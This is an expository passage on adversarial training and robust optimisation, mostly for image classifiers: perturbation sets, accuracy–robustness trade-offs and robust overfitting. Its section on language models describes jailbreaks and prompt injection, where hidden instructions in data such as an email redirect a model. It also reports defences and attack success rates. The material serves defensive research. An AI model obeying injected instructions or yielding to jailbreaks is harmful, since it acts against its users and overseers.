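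DALE also limits the clean loss. Training minimises the worst-case loss plus $\nu$ times the clean loss, raising $\nu$ when the clean loss exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Robey and colleagues proved that the empirical version of this problem comes close to the constrained optimum if the loss is convex in the network's output, some network has a clean loss strictly below the limit, and the average of any two networks' outputs is nearly the output of a third. Very large networks may nearly satisfy the last condition. The result also assumes exact solutions of the inner maximisation and of the minimisation over $\theta$, so the difficulty of solving them remains.

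The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a limit of 8/255. TRADES and MART are two established variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Limit on clean loss | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | None | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | None | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE | 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE | 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE | 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |

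With $\nu$ fixed at values from 0.1 to 1, robust accuracy was between 45.7% and 49.5%, so adjusting the weight during training seems to help. The main table includes results only for FGSM and PGD, and AutoAttack could easily change the ranking of methods two or three points apart.

### Sharing perturbations across a batch

The condition $\gamma>\kappa$ makes the theory hold by weakening the adversary. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* and look for a method that works for any penalty $\gamma$. They point out that even bounding a network's slope is NP-hard, and that computable bounds for AlexNet reach about a million. A penalty safely above the curvature $\kappa$ would leave the perturbed images almost unchanged.

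Their idea is that the inner problems for different inputs have the same loss and differ only in the starting point. If every input goes to its best destination, no exchange of destinations can reduce the total movement cost. An exchange leaves the total loss unchanged, so a cheaper one would improve the penalised loss of at least one input, which was already at its maximum. Mathematicians call this property *cyclical monotonicity*. (With fixed labels, the argument applies only among images of the same class, because otherwise the exchange changes the losses.)

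Separate gradient ascents can violate it. In their example, ascent sends the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6, but the total would be only 28.0 if the points swapped destinations. At least one ascent must therefore have stopped at a local maximum.

*Multi-start particle ascent* (MPA) uses this. It moves each input in the batch to whichever current candidate gives it the highest penalised loss, runs gradient ascent from there, and repeats. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that for any positive penalty weight and any tolerance $\epsilon$, the average penalised loss is within $\epsilon$ of the global maximum with high probability if the batch is large enough.

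That proof relies on the batch being so large that, for almost every input, some other input already lies next to the best destination for that input. The first reassignment then finds a nearly optimal point, and later steps can't make it worse. The proof doesn't depend on the gradient steps and works even with only one. The method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal point for the same reason that trying every point on a fine enough grid is.

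The required batch size grows at least in proportion to $\epsilon^{-m/2}$, where $m$ is the number of values in an input. Halving the tolerance doubles the batch in two dimensions, but multiplies it by $2^{1536}$, or about $10^{462}$, for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The experiments used batches of 256. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth. They also acknowledge that MPA with a small batch can do worse than plain ascent, because ascent from a better starting point may end at a lower peak.

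The other assumptions also fail for photographs. The input gradient has to change at a bounded rate, which excludes ReLUs, and the data must have a positive density everywhere, so that any array of numbers could turn up as a training image. The ascent step must be shorter than $2/(\kappa'+2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the price per unit of squared distance (so $\gamma=2\lambda$) and $\kappa'$ is the bound on curvature. At the price used for CIFAR-10, $\lambda=30$, that is at most 0.033, but the reported steps were 0.1 and 0.05. (They might satisfy the condition if the code averages the objective over the batch, as the paper does for its adaptive steps.)

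A second method drops the global guarantee. It trains an auxiliary network to produce the perturbed inputs. The network is the gradient of a convex function, so it is cyclically monotone. This property is necessary for the best attack but far from sufficient, since an adversary that leaves every input unchanged also has it.

Both methods did well on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5:

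| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% |
| Plain ascent with a price | 90.1% | 48.9% |
| PGD with a fixed limit | 90.1% | 50.3% |
| MPA | 91.4% | 54.5% |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.4% | 57.7% |

Sharing candidates seems unlikely to explain MPA's advantage here. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two photographs that differ by 10 on the 0-to-255 scale at every value are 2.2 apart. At this penalty weight, moving one to the other's position incurs a penalty of about 142, which the gain in loss would outweigh only if the network gave the correct label a probability of about $10^{-62}$. Exchanges should therefore happen almost exclusively between near-duplicates. MPA also ran 30 ascent steps per image, compared with 20 for plain ascent, and used a different step size, so part of the gain may come from a more thorough search around each image.

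## Choosing the perturbation set and paying for robustness

A robustness guarantee covers only the chosen perturbation set. Researchers in classical robust optimisation can often justify their sets with a probability, while those in deep learning mostly choose a norm and a size limit by convention. The choice also affects how much accuracy a network loses on unperturbed inputs.

### Sets that come with a probability

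Suppose a van must carry 100 crates that nominally weigh 10 kg each, but each may be up to 1 kg heavier or lighter. Soyster's approach requires a capacity of 1,100 kg. If the errors are independent and average zero, this is far more than the van needs, because heavy and light crates mostly offset each other.

Let $\xi_j$, between −1 and 1, be the error in crate $j$. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski protect only against error vectors of Euclidean length up to $\Omega$. (This set is a ball here, and an ellipsoid when the errors have different sizes.) In a linear constraint that multiplies each error by a coefficient $c_j$, the worst total in the set is $\Omega\|c\|$, and

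$$P\Big(\sum_jc_j\xi_j>\Omega\|c\|\Big)\le e^{-\Omega^2/2}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a mean-zero variable $\xi$ between −1 and 1 satisfies $\mathbb E[e^{t\xi}]\le e^{t^2/2}$. For any $s>0$, Markov's inequality and independence then bound the probability by $e^{s^2\|c\|^2/2-s\Omega\|c\|}$, which is smallest at $s=\Omega/\|c\|$, where it equals $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. For the van, $\Omega=3.72$ limits the risk of overloading to 0.1%. Since $\|c\|=10$, this requires a capacity of only 1,037 kg.

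Bertsimas and Sim's budget set, in which at most $\Gamma$ of the $n$ coefficients deviate, has a similar bound. Bertsimas and colleagues give it as $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$ for independent, symmetric errors. Protecting against 38 overweight crates requires 1,038 kg and limits the risk to 0.07%. The savings depend on having many errors. With three crates and $\Gamma=2$, the bound is 51%, which is too weak to be useful.

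The errors that usually occur lie outside both sets. All 100 crates will normally deviate a little, which puts the errors outside the budget set, and uniformly distributed errors have a typical length of 5.8, which puts them well outside the ball. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only the total weight, which is linear in the errors. A deep network's loss is not linear in the perturbation, so this argument does not apply to it.

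Independence between the errors matters just as much. If one faulty scale gives every crate the same uniformly distributed error, a capacity of 1,037 kg is too small 31% of the time. An adversary deliberately coordinates the errors. In the linear MNIST example, adversarially chosen changes shifted the score 28 times as far as typical random changes.

### The convention for images

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) uses limits of 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the same as Mądry and colleagues in 2017. These limits have no probability attached. They are a poor proxy for changes that people would not notice or that would not alter the correct answer. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values by their full range, about 32 times the CIFAR-10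 limit.

A classifier protected under one norm may have little protection under another. Two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images, each of which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, illustrate this. One classifier gives every value a weight of 1/3,072, and the other gives a single value a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The table shows how far an adversary can shift each classifier's score.

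| Limit | Equal weights | Single weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 on each value | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 on Euclidean length | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| 12 on the sum of absolute changes | 0.004 | 1 |

An adversary with the first limit does equal harm to both classifiers, so training against it gives no reason to avoid the second. (The last entry is 1 because a value cannot change by more than its whole range.)

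### Training against several norms

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tested this on deep networks. It trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 against each of these three limits separately, and then against all three in three different ways:

- MAX runs a separate attack for each norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- AVG trains on all three perturbations.
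- Multi steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation. At every step it tries a move suited to each norm, projects each result onto the matching ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss.

The evaluation used 1,000 test images, ten restarts, and attacks both with and without gradients. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

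| Training | Clean | 0.03 per value | Euclidean 0.5 | Sum 12 | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-value limit only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Euclidean limit only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Sum limit only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

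The network trained only on the per-value limit loses most of its robustness when the adversary may use the other norms. Training with MSD instead raises accuracy against all attacks from 15.6% to 47.0% and lowers accuracy under the per-value limit by only 2.7 points. The network trained on the sum limit fails even against attacks with that limit. It resists PGD reasonably well but not the attacks that ignore gradients, which suggests gradient masking.

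If each attack found the true maximum over its own perturbation set, MAX would solve the inner problem for the union exactly, because the maximum over a union is the largest of the separate maxima. MSD's advantage therefore comes from the attacks being inexact.

Widening the set lowered accuracy much more on MNIST. A network trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel was correct on 90.3% of digits under that limit, but on only 3.7% when the adversary could also make changes within a Euclidean limit of 2 or a sum limit of 10. Training with MSD raised the second figure to 58.4% but lowered the first to 62.7%. The networks trained on the per-pixel limit had learned filters that act as thresholds. Such a filter can remove a change of 0.3 to an almost black pixel, but a Euclidean limit of 2 lets an adversary change eleven pixels by 0.6 each.

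The union still covers only the kinds of perturbation that someone thought to include. It leaves out rotations and blurring, for example, and doesn't allow two kinds of perturbation at full strength together. Max Kaufmann and colleagues later built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with eighteen new attacks outside the usual norm balls. They found that existing robustness measures do not capture how well a network withstands attacks it was not trained on.

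### Sets that change the right answer

The perturbation set can't simply be made large enough to include everything. If an adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.5, it can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes.

The min-max problem still has a solution, but a useless one. If a network gives the grey image probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$, its average worst-case cross-entropy is at least

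$$-\frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\ln p_k\ \ge\ \ln10\approx2.30.$$

A network that ignores its input and always gives each class a probability of 10% reaches this minimum.

Smaller limits can also be too large for some images. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that changes of up to 0.4 per pixel can turn one MNIST digit into another to human readers. A network certified at that limit is guaranteed to misclassify the changed image because it keeps the original label.

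Even 8/255 may be slightly too large for CIFAR-10. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study on attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people's accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some images no longer showed their original class. Aiming for 100% robust accuracy would therefore be a mistake.

### The price of robustness

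In *The Price of Robustness*, the 2004 paper that introduced the budget set, Bertsimas and Sim chose the most valuable load from 200 items with uncertain weights. Protecting against every possible error reduced the value by 5.5%. Protecting against errors in about 37 weights reduced it by only 1.5%, and the risk of exceeding the capacity was at most 0.6%. (The exponential bound above gives about 3%, but they used a tighter one.) The NETLIB solutions also lost little, at most 1% of their objective.

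Robustness can even improve performance when the data are wrong. In the portfolio experiment of Bertsimas and colleagues, the exact solution did best on the original returns, but after random changes of up to 2% to those returns, at least one of the robust portfolios always beat it.

Robust training hurts image classifiers more. In the table above, training against the per-value limit gives a clean accuracy of 83.3%, about ten points below the 93.1% of the ordinary ResNet-18 in the previous section. Robey reports that the trade-off in DALE's results also appears with the larger ResNet-50.

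The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk with larger networks and tens of millions of generated training images. The two 2023 networks that scored 71.1% and 70.7% under AutoAttack classify about 93.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images. The best ordinary classifiers exceed 99% on clean images, so robust networks are still about six points less accurate.

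These losses are harder to interpret than the loss in objective value from making a linear program robust. For a linear program, a solver finds both the ordinary and the robust optimum, so the difference between their values is due to the perturbation set alone. A network may lose accuracy because the set makes some loss unavoidable, because training found poor parameters, or because there were too few training examples.

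### When a loss of accuracy is unavoidable

In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong measurement, which equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. It also has many weak measurements, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the correct label. With 10,000 weak measurements and a mean of $0.03y$, their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

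An adversary who may change each measurement by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak measurement from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the average is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No other classifier can avoid the trade-off. An attacked positive input with a strong measurement of +1 looks exactly like an unattacked negative input whose strong measurement is wrong. The strong measurement is +1 for 95% of positive inputs and 5% of negative inputs, so labelling such inputs positive gains 19 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses on clean data. No other labelling gives a higher ratio, so a classifier with a clean error rate of $e$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19e$, which is 19% for a clean error rate of 1%.

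This limit holds even with unlimited training data, but only because the two classes overlap after the attack. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that classes in real image collections are well separated. They found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value. Perturbing both images by 8/255 could reduce that difference by at most 0.063, less than a third of it.

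If all images from different classes are at least $s$ apart, giving each input the label of its nearest image is both accurate and robust. An image perturbed by less than $s/2$ is still closer to its original position than to any image of another class. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the loss of accuracy on training methods.

Their measurements show that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the images they measured, but not that the underlying classes are separated. The example of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though its trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable for new inputs. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from that example, any two inputs of different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far more than the 0.12 gap that two perturbations could close. Human vision is probably better evidence that accuracy and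 robustness are compatible for photographs, since people do well on both clean and attacked images.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the trade-off adjustable. It starts from the fact that robust error is the sum of two parts: the share of inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The training loss has a term for each part:

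$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the second list differs from the first. The second term penalises changes in the output under attack and doesn't use the correct label.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 on clean inputs and 0.5 under attack. The two terms of the loss are then 0.22 and $0.19\beta$. For a network that always answers 0.5, they are 0.69 and 0. With $\beta=1$ the first network has the lower total loss (0.42 against 0.69), but with $\beta=6$ the constant network does (0.69 against 1.38). On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD attack from 49.1% to 56.6%.

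### Language models

Even defining a reasonable perturbation set is hard for text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of change in meaning. The set is also too large to search exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

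Some defences therefore define the perturbation set over embeddings, the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens, because embeddings can change by small amounts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach for jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. PGD moves the embedding of each token in a harmful request by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean length to make a harmful answer more likely. Training then teaches the model to prefer a safe answer.

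This set may not contain any attack that a person could type. Most points in the ball correspond to no text, and if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the original request is the only text in it. The perturbation also leaves the prompt's length unchanged, while many jailbreaks work by adding a suffix. Even an exact solution of the min-max problem would then guarantee nothing about real attacks, so any protection against them would have to generalise from perturbations inside the set to attacks outside it.

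There is some evidence that it does. Fu and Wang studied a simplified model, a linear transformer trained on regression problems, and proved an upper bound on its error under suffix attacks. The bound falls as the radius of the embedding ball grows, but showing that a small radius does worse would require a lower bound. They also added a penalty to make the embedding matrix stretch different directions more equally, and report a better balance of robustness and usefulness on six language models and six kinds of jailbreak.

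*MixAT* (2025) reports that training on only embedding attacks or only text attacks limits how well the defence generalises, and combines the two. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier result that training on suffixes of length n can protect against suffixes of length on the order of n². Training against a small perturbation set can therefore sometimes protect against a much larger one.

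Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, had less success with embeddings. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model processes, such as an email. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injection, optimised them for five or ten steps, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ignore the resulting injections. Across six versions of this method, injections succeeded on 2.2% to 7.0% of test examples, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text templates. One version also reduced the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on templates.

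That comparison used only fixed test attacks, which reveal little about the worst case. The model trained on templates looks nearly secure against them but fails almost completely when an attacker adapts the text to it. Chen and colleagues therefore trained on text that another language model had optimised against the current model, keeping the best of 240 attempts for each example. The table shows how often injections succeeded. The last three columns show results for attacks not used in training.

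| Training | Fixed templates | Genetic search, 800 attempts | TAP, 800 attempts | PISmith, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Fixed templates | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Optimised text | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Optimised text, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

The SecPO loss resembles TRADES because it pulls the model's output on an injected input towards the original model's output on the same input without the injection. The previous loss instead kept the model close to the original model's insecure behaviour on the injected input.

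Training for this robustness barely changed the model's ordinary ability, with an average score on six tests of 46.9% before training and 47.5% after. One likely reason is that different markers separate trusted instructions from untrusted data, and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker cannot forge them. A rule that is both useful and secure therefore exists, as it does for well-separated classes. The defence doesn't cover cases where the model must work out for itself which text to trust.

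These success rates, like those of any attack, are only lower bounds. A verifier can look for a proof that an image classifier is robust because the classifier's perturbation set is explicitly defined. It has nothing comparable to certify for this defence, whose perturbation set is whatever text the search finds.

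## From low training loss to few errors on new inputs

Suppose that training solved the min-max problem and left every training image with a low worst-case cross-entropy. But people who use the network care about how many new images an adversary can make it misclassify. The classical guarantee does not cover this, because it applies to the loss rather than the number of errors, and only to the training images, which are only a sample.

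### The largest loss need not be an error

Training uses cross-entropy as a *surrogate loss*, a smooth stand-in for the count of errors. The count itself is useless to gradient methods because it stays constant until a label flips. Minimising cross-entropy is safe, because a loss below $\ln2$ rules out an error. Maximising it, as an attack does, is less safe. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the adversary can choose between two perturbations:

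| Perturbation | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Best wrong score minus correct score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.08 | −0.03 | No |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly returns A, and the image counts as robust although B fools the network.

This can't happen with two classes, where the loss exceeds $\ln2$ exactly when the correct class has a probability below one half. With $K$ classes, a loss above $\ln K$ guarantees an error, but a loss between $\ln2$ and $\ln K$ can occur with or without one. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30.

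The mismatch probably helps explain why Auto-PGD fooled networks more often with Croce and Hein's loss than with cross-entropy.

### Separate objectives for attack and training

In the paper *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Cevher, Alexander Robey and their co-authors propose that the attack and the training should optimise different things. Let $f_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ before it converts scores into probabilities. Their problem is

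$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)\quad\text{where }\delta_i^*\text{ maximises}\ \max_{k\ne y_i}\big[f_k(x_i+\delta)-f_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\big]\text{ over }\delta\in S.$$

Training still minimises cross-entropy, but the attack now maximises the lead of the best wrong class. If the largest lead is positive, the perturbation produces an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no permitted perturbation causes an error. In the table above, this attack picks B. The algorithm, BETA, runs a separate gradient ascent for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. Its guarantee, like PGD's, requires true maxima, which are still NP-hard to find for ReLU networks.

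The paper claims that the usual min-max problem loses all guarantees on robustness. This goes too far. If any perturbation fools the network on input $i$, then $\delta_i^*$ does, and an error costs at least $\ln2$. The share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified is therefore at most

$$\frac{1}{n\ln2}\sum_iL(\theta,x_i+\delta_i^*,y_i)\ \le\ \frac1{n\ln2}\sum_i\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

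Both objectives limit the number of errors, and the new one limits it more tightly. If training brought the loss at A below $\ln2$, the loss at B would be even lower and the model would classify B correctly. The mismatch matters when training can't get the loss that low, as on CIFAR-10.

The new formulation also gives something up. Danskin's theorem lets training ignore how the worst perturbation moves when the parameters change, because the training loss is at its maximum there. With three or more classes, $\delta_i^*$ need not maximise the training loss, so its movement can matter even for tiny steps. (If the perturbation sits firmly in a corner of the permitted cube, it doesn't move and the gradient is correct.)

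Cevher and co-authors trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows accuracies for the best checkpoint, which they chose using held-out images, and for the last checkpoint.

| Training | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
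| TRADES | 81.6% | 47.8% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| MART | 78.8% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Networks trained with BETA keep their robustness until the end of training, while the others lose several points of accuracy under PGD. At the best checkpoint, BETA has no clear advantage. Small differences here mean little, since Auto-PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, fooled the last checkpoint of the PGD-trained network less often than plain PGD did.

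With 30 steps, BETA attacked nine published networks and gave accuracy figures within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. But strong attacks already did not rely on cross-entropy alone. One component of AutoAttack, like BETA, targets wrong classes one at a time, and it matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps.

### Which losses are consistent under attack

A surrogate loss is *consistent* if, whenever a classifier's surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, its error rate does too. Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and many other convex losses are consistent without an adversary if the learner can choose any function, but no convex loss is consistent when there is an adversary.

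A classifier can have a worst-case loss close to the minimum and still be wrong on every example. Suppose every example sits at $x=0$ and its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A classifier that gives the same score everywhere is wrong half the time, and no classifier can do better. Another classifier gives a score of 0.01 at $x=0$ and −0.01 everywhere else. The adversary keeps the negative examples at $x=0$ and moves the positive ones slightly, so this classifier is always wrong. Its worst-case logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{0.01})=0.698$, while the minimum is 0.693. As the two scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches the minimum but the error rate stays at 100%. The same construction works for every convex loss $\varphi$ of the margin, because the average of $\varphi(s)$ and $\varphi(-s)$ is never below $\varphi(0)$.

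Natalie Frank and Jonathan Niles-Weed worked out in 2023 which losses avoid this problem. For two classes and a continuous loss $\varphi$ that falls as the margin grows, the condition is that $\tfrac12(\varphi(s)+\varphi(-s))$ is below $\varphi(0)$ for some $s$. The ramp loss, which is the hinge loss capped at 1, meets this condition. Its value at zero is 1, but the average of its values at 1 and −1 is only 0.5, so scores near zero no longer give the lowest average loss. The drawback is that the ramp loss is flat for misclassified inputs, so they contribute no gradient.

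That theorem lets the learner choose any measurable function, and the literature on restricted families is less settled. Cevher and co-authors recount that Han Bao and colleagues (2020) and Laurent Meunier and colleagues (2022) claimed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, although some non-convex losses are. Calibration is a weaker condition than consistency and is defined for each input separately. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues challenged these conclusions in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models. They argued, among other things, that a calibrated loss can still be inconsistent. Under attack, the loss at one input also depends on the scores at neighbouring inputs, so the scores that are best for each input separately may be incompatible.

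I would not blame inconsistency for much of what goes wrong on photographs, though, because the counterexample needs labels that are a coin toss.

 If some classifier can bring the worst-case cross-entropy to zero, the $\ln2$ bound forces its errors to zero as well.

### Why robustness can take more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a simple model in which one training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier but not a robust one. Each input is a vector $\theta^*$ or its negative, depending on its class, plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry.

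Suppose $\theta^*$ has 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, and $\sigma=5$. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as its weights. With one example, each weight is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier sums over the entries to compute a score, so the error rate on clean inputs is about 0.004%.

An adversary who can change each entry by 0.5 can lower the margin by half the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise in the weights doesn't cancel. This reduction is about 20,000 and the typical margin is 10,000, so the attack almost always succeeds. With five training examples it still succeeds more than 40% of the time, but with ten only about 0.4%.

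With $n$ examples, the noise in each weight is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. For robustness, this noise must be at most roughly the size of the true weight, so $n$ must be of order $\sigma^2$. One example suffices for clean accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most of order $d^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. When $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, robustness takes on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a logarithmic factor.

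The extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice in the same model. This is plausible because a classifier trained on one example already labels almost every clean input correctly, so it could supply the missing labels.

### Bounds for a whole family of models

Most guarantees about new data rely on *uniform convergence*. They bound the gap between training loss and expected loss for every model in a family at once, so the bound also holds for whichever model training selects. In his thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), Omar Montasser writes that all the earlier approaches to robust generalisation he knows of are based on uniform convergence.

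A common measure of the family's size is its Rademacher complexity, which is how well its losses can match random signs $s_i=\pm1$:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns_i\,L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

For linear classifiers, the attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from every margin. The average of $n$ random signs has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, so the attack adds at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\max_w\|w\|_*}{\sqrt n}$$

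to the complexity of the margins. Under a per-pixel limit, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If training keeps only the Euclidean length of $w$ below $W$, that sum can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, and the extra term grows with the dimension. If training limits the sum itself, the dimension drops out. Dong Yin and colleagues proved bounds of this kind in 2018.

*The best algorithm for adversarial training* proves that, for linear models, a steepest-descent method matched to the perturbation set optimises a better bound than gradient descent does. Gradient descent favours weights with a small Euclidean length, which is the wrong measure for per-pixel attacks.

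For the linear MNIST classifier with weights of ±0.05, a limit of 0.1 and 60,000 examples, the extra term is 3.92/245 = 0.016, so the bound is informative. Bounds for deep networks typically multiply the norms of all the weight matrices, which can make them too large to be informative. Ten layers with a norm of 3 each, for example, give a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

### When the right classifier lies outside the family

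In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that choosing a classifier from a fixed family can fail however much data there is. A simplified version of their construction has $3m$ inputs, all with the label +1. Every classifier in the family labels all of them correctly, but at $m$ of them a permitted perturbation changes its answer to −1. The family contains one classifier for each choice of $m$ inputs, and no perturbation changes the answer of more than one classifier.

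The data come from only $2m$ of the inputs, so one classifier in the family is perfectly robust on them. After seeing $m$ examples, the learner can avoid blind spots at those inputs, but it must still put $m$ blind spots among the rest. The examples give no information about which of the remaining inputs can occur, so on average at least a quarter of the data fall on a blind spot. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough for a family that combines these cases for every $m$. Ordinary learning is easy here, because the VC dimension is only 1.

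A classifier that always answers +1 is perfectly robust, but it isn't in the family. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner that may choose a classifier outside the family can always succeed if the family's VC dimension is finite. Their guarantee sometimes requires a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, which makes it meaningless for a network with millions of parameters. The negative result is just as uninformative about any particular network, because it relies on specially built perturbation sets.

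### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least get no worse, long after they fit their training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate at epoch 100. The loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but accuracy on attacked test images dropped to 48.6%. The same thing happened on other data sets:

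| Data set | Per-pixel limit | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Stopping training early recovers the lost robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point, the network reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack used in the TRADES paper, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress since PGD training therefore came from early stopping. Choosing the stopping point on 1,000 held-out images instead of the test set lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

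Other remedies did worse than early stopping, which gave 53.1% with a smaller network. Penalties on the weights gave at most 47.0% at the end of training. Covering patches of the training images gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Larger networks were more robust, but they also overfitted.

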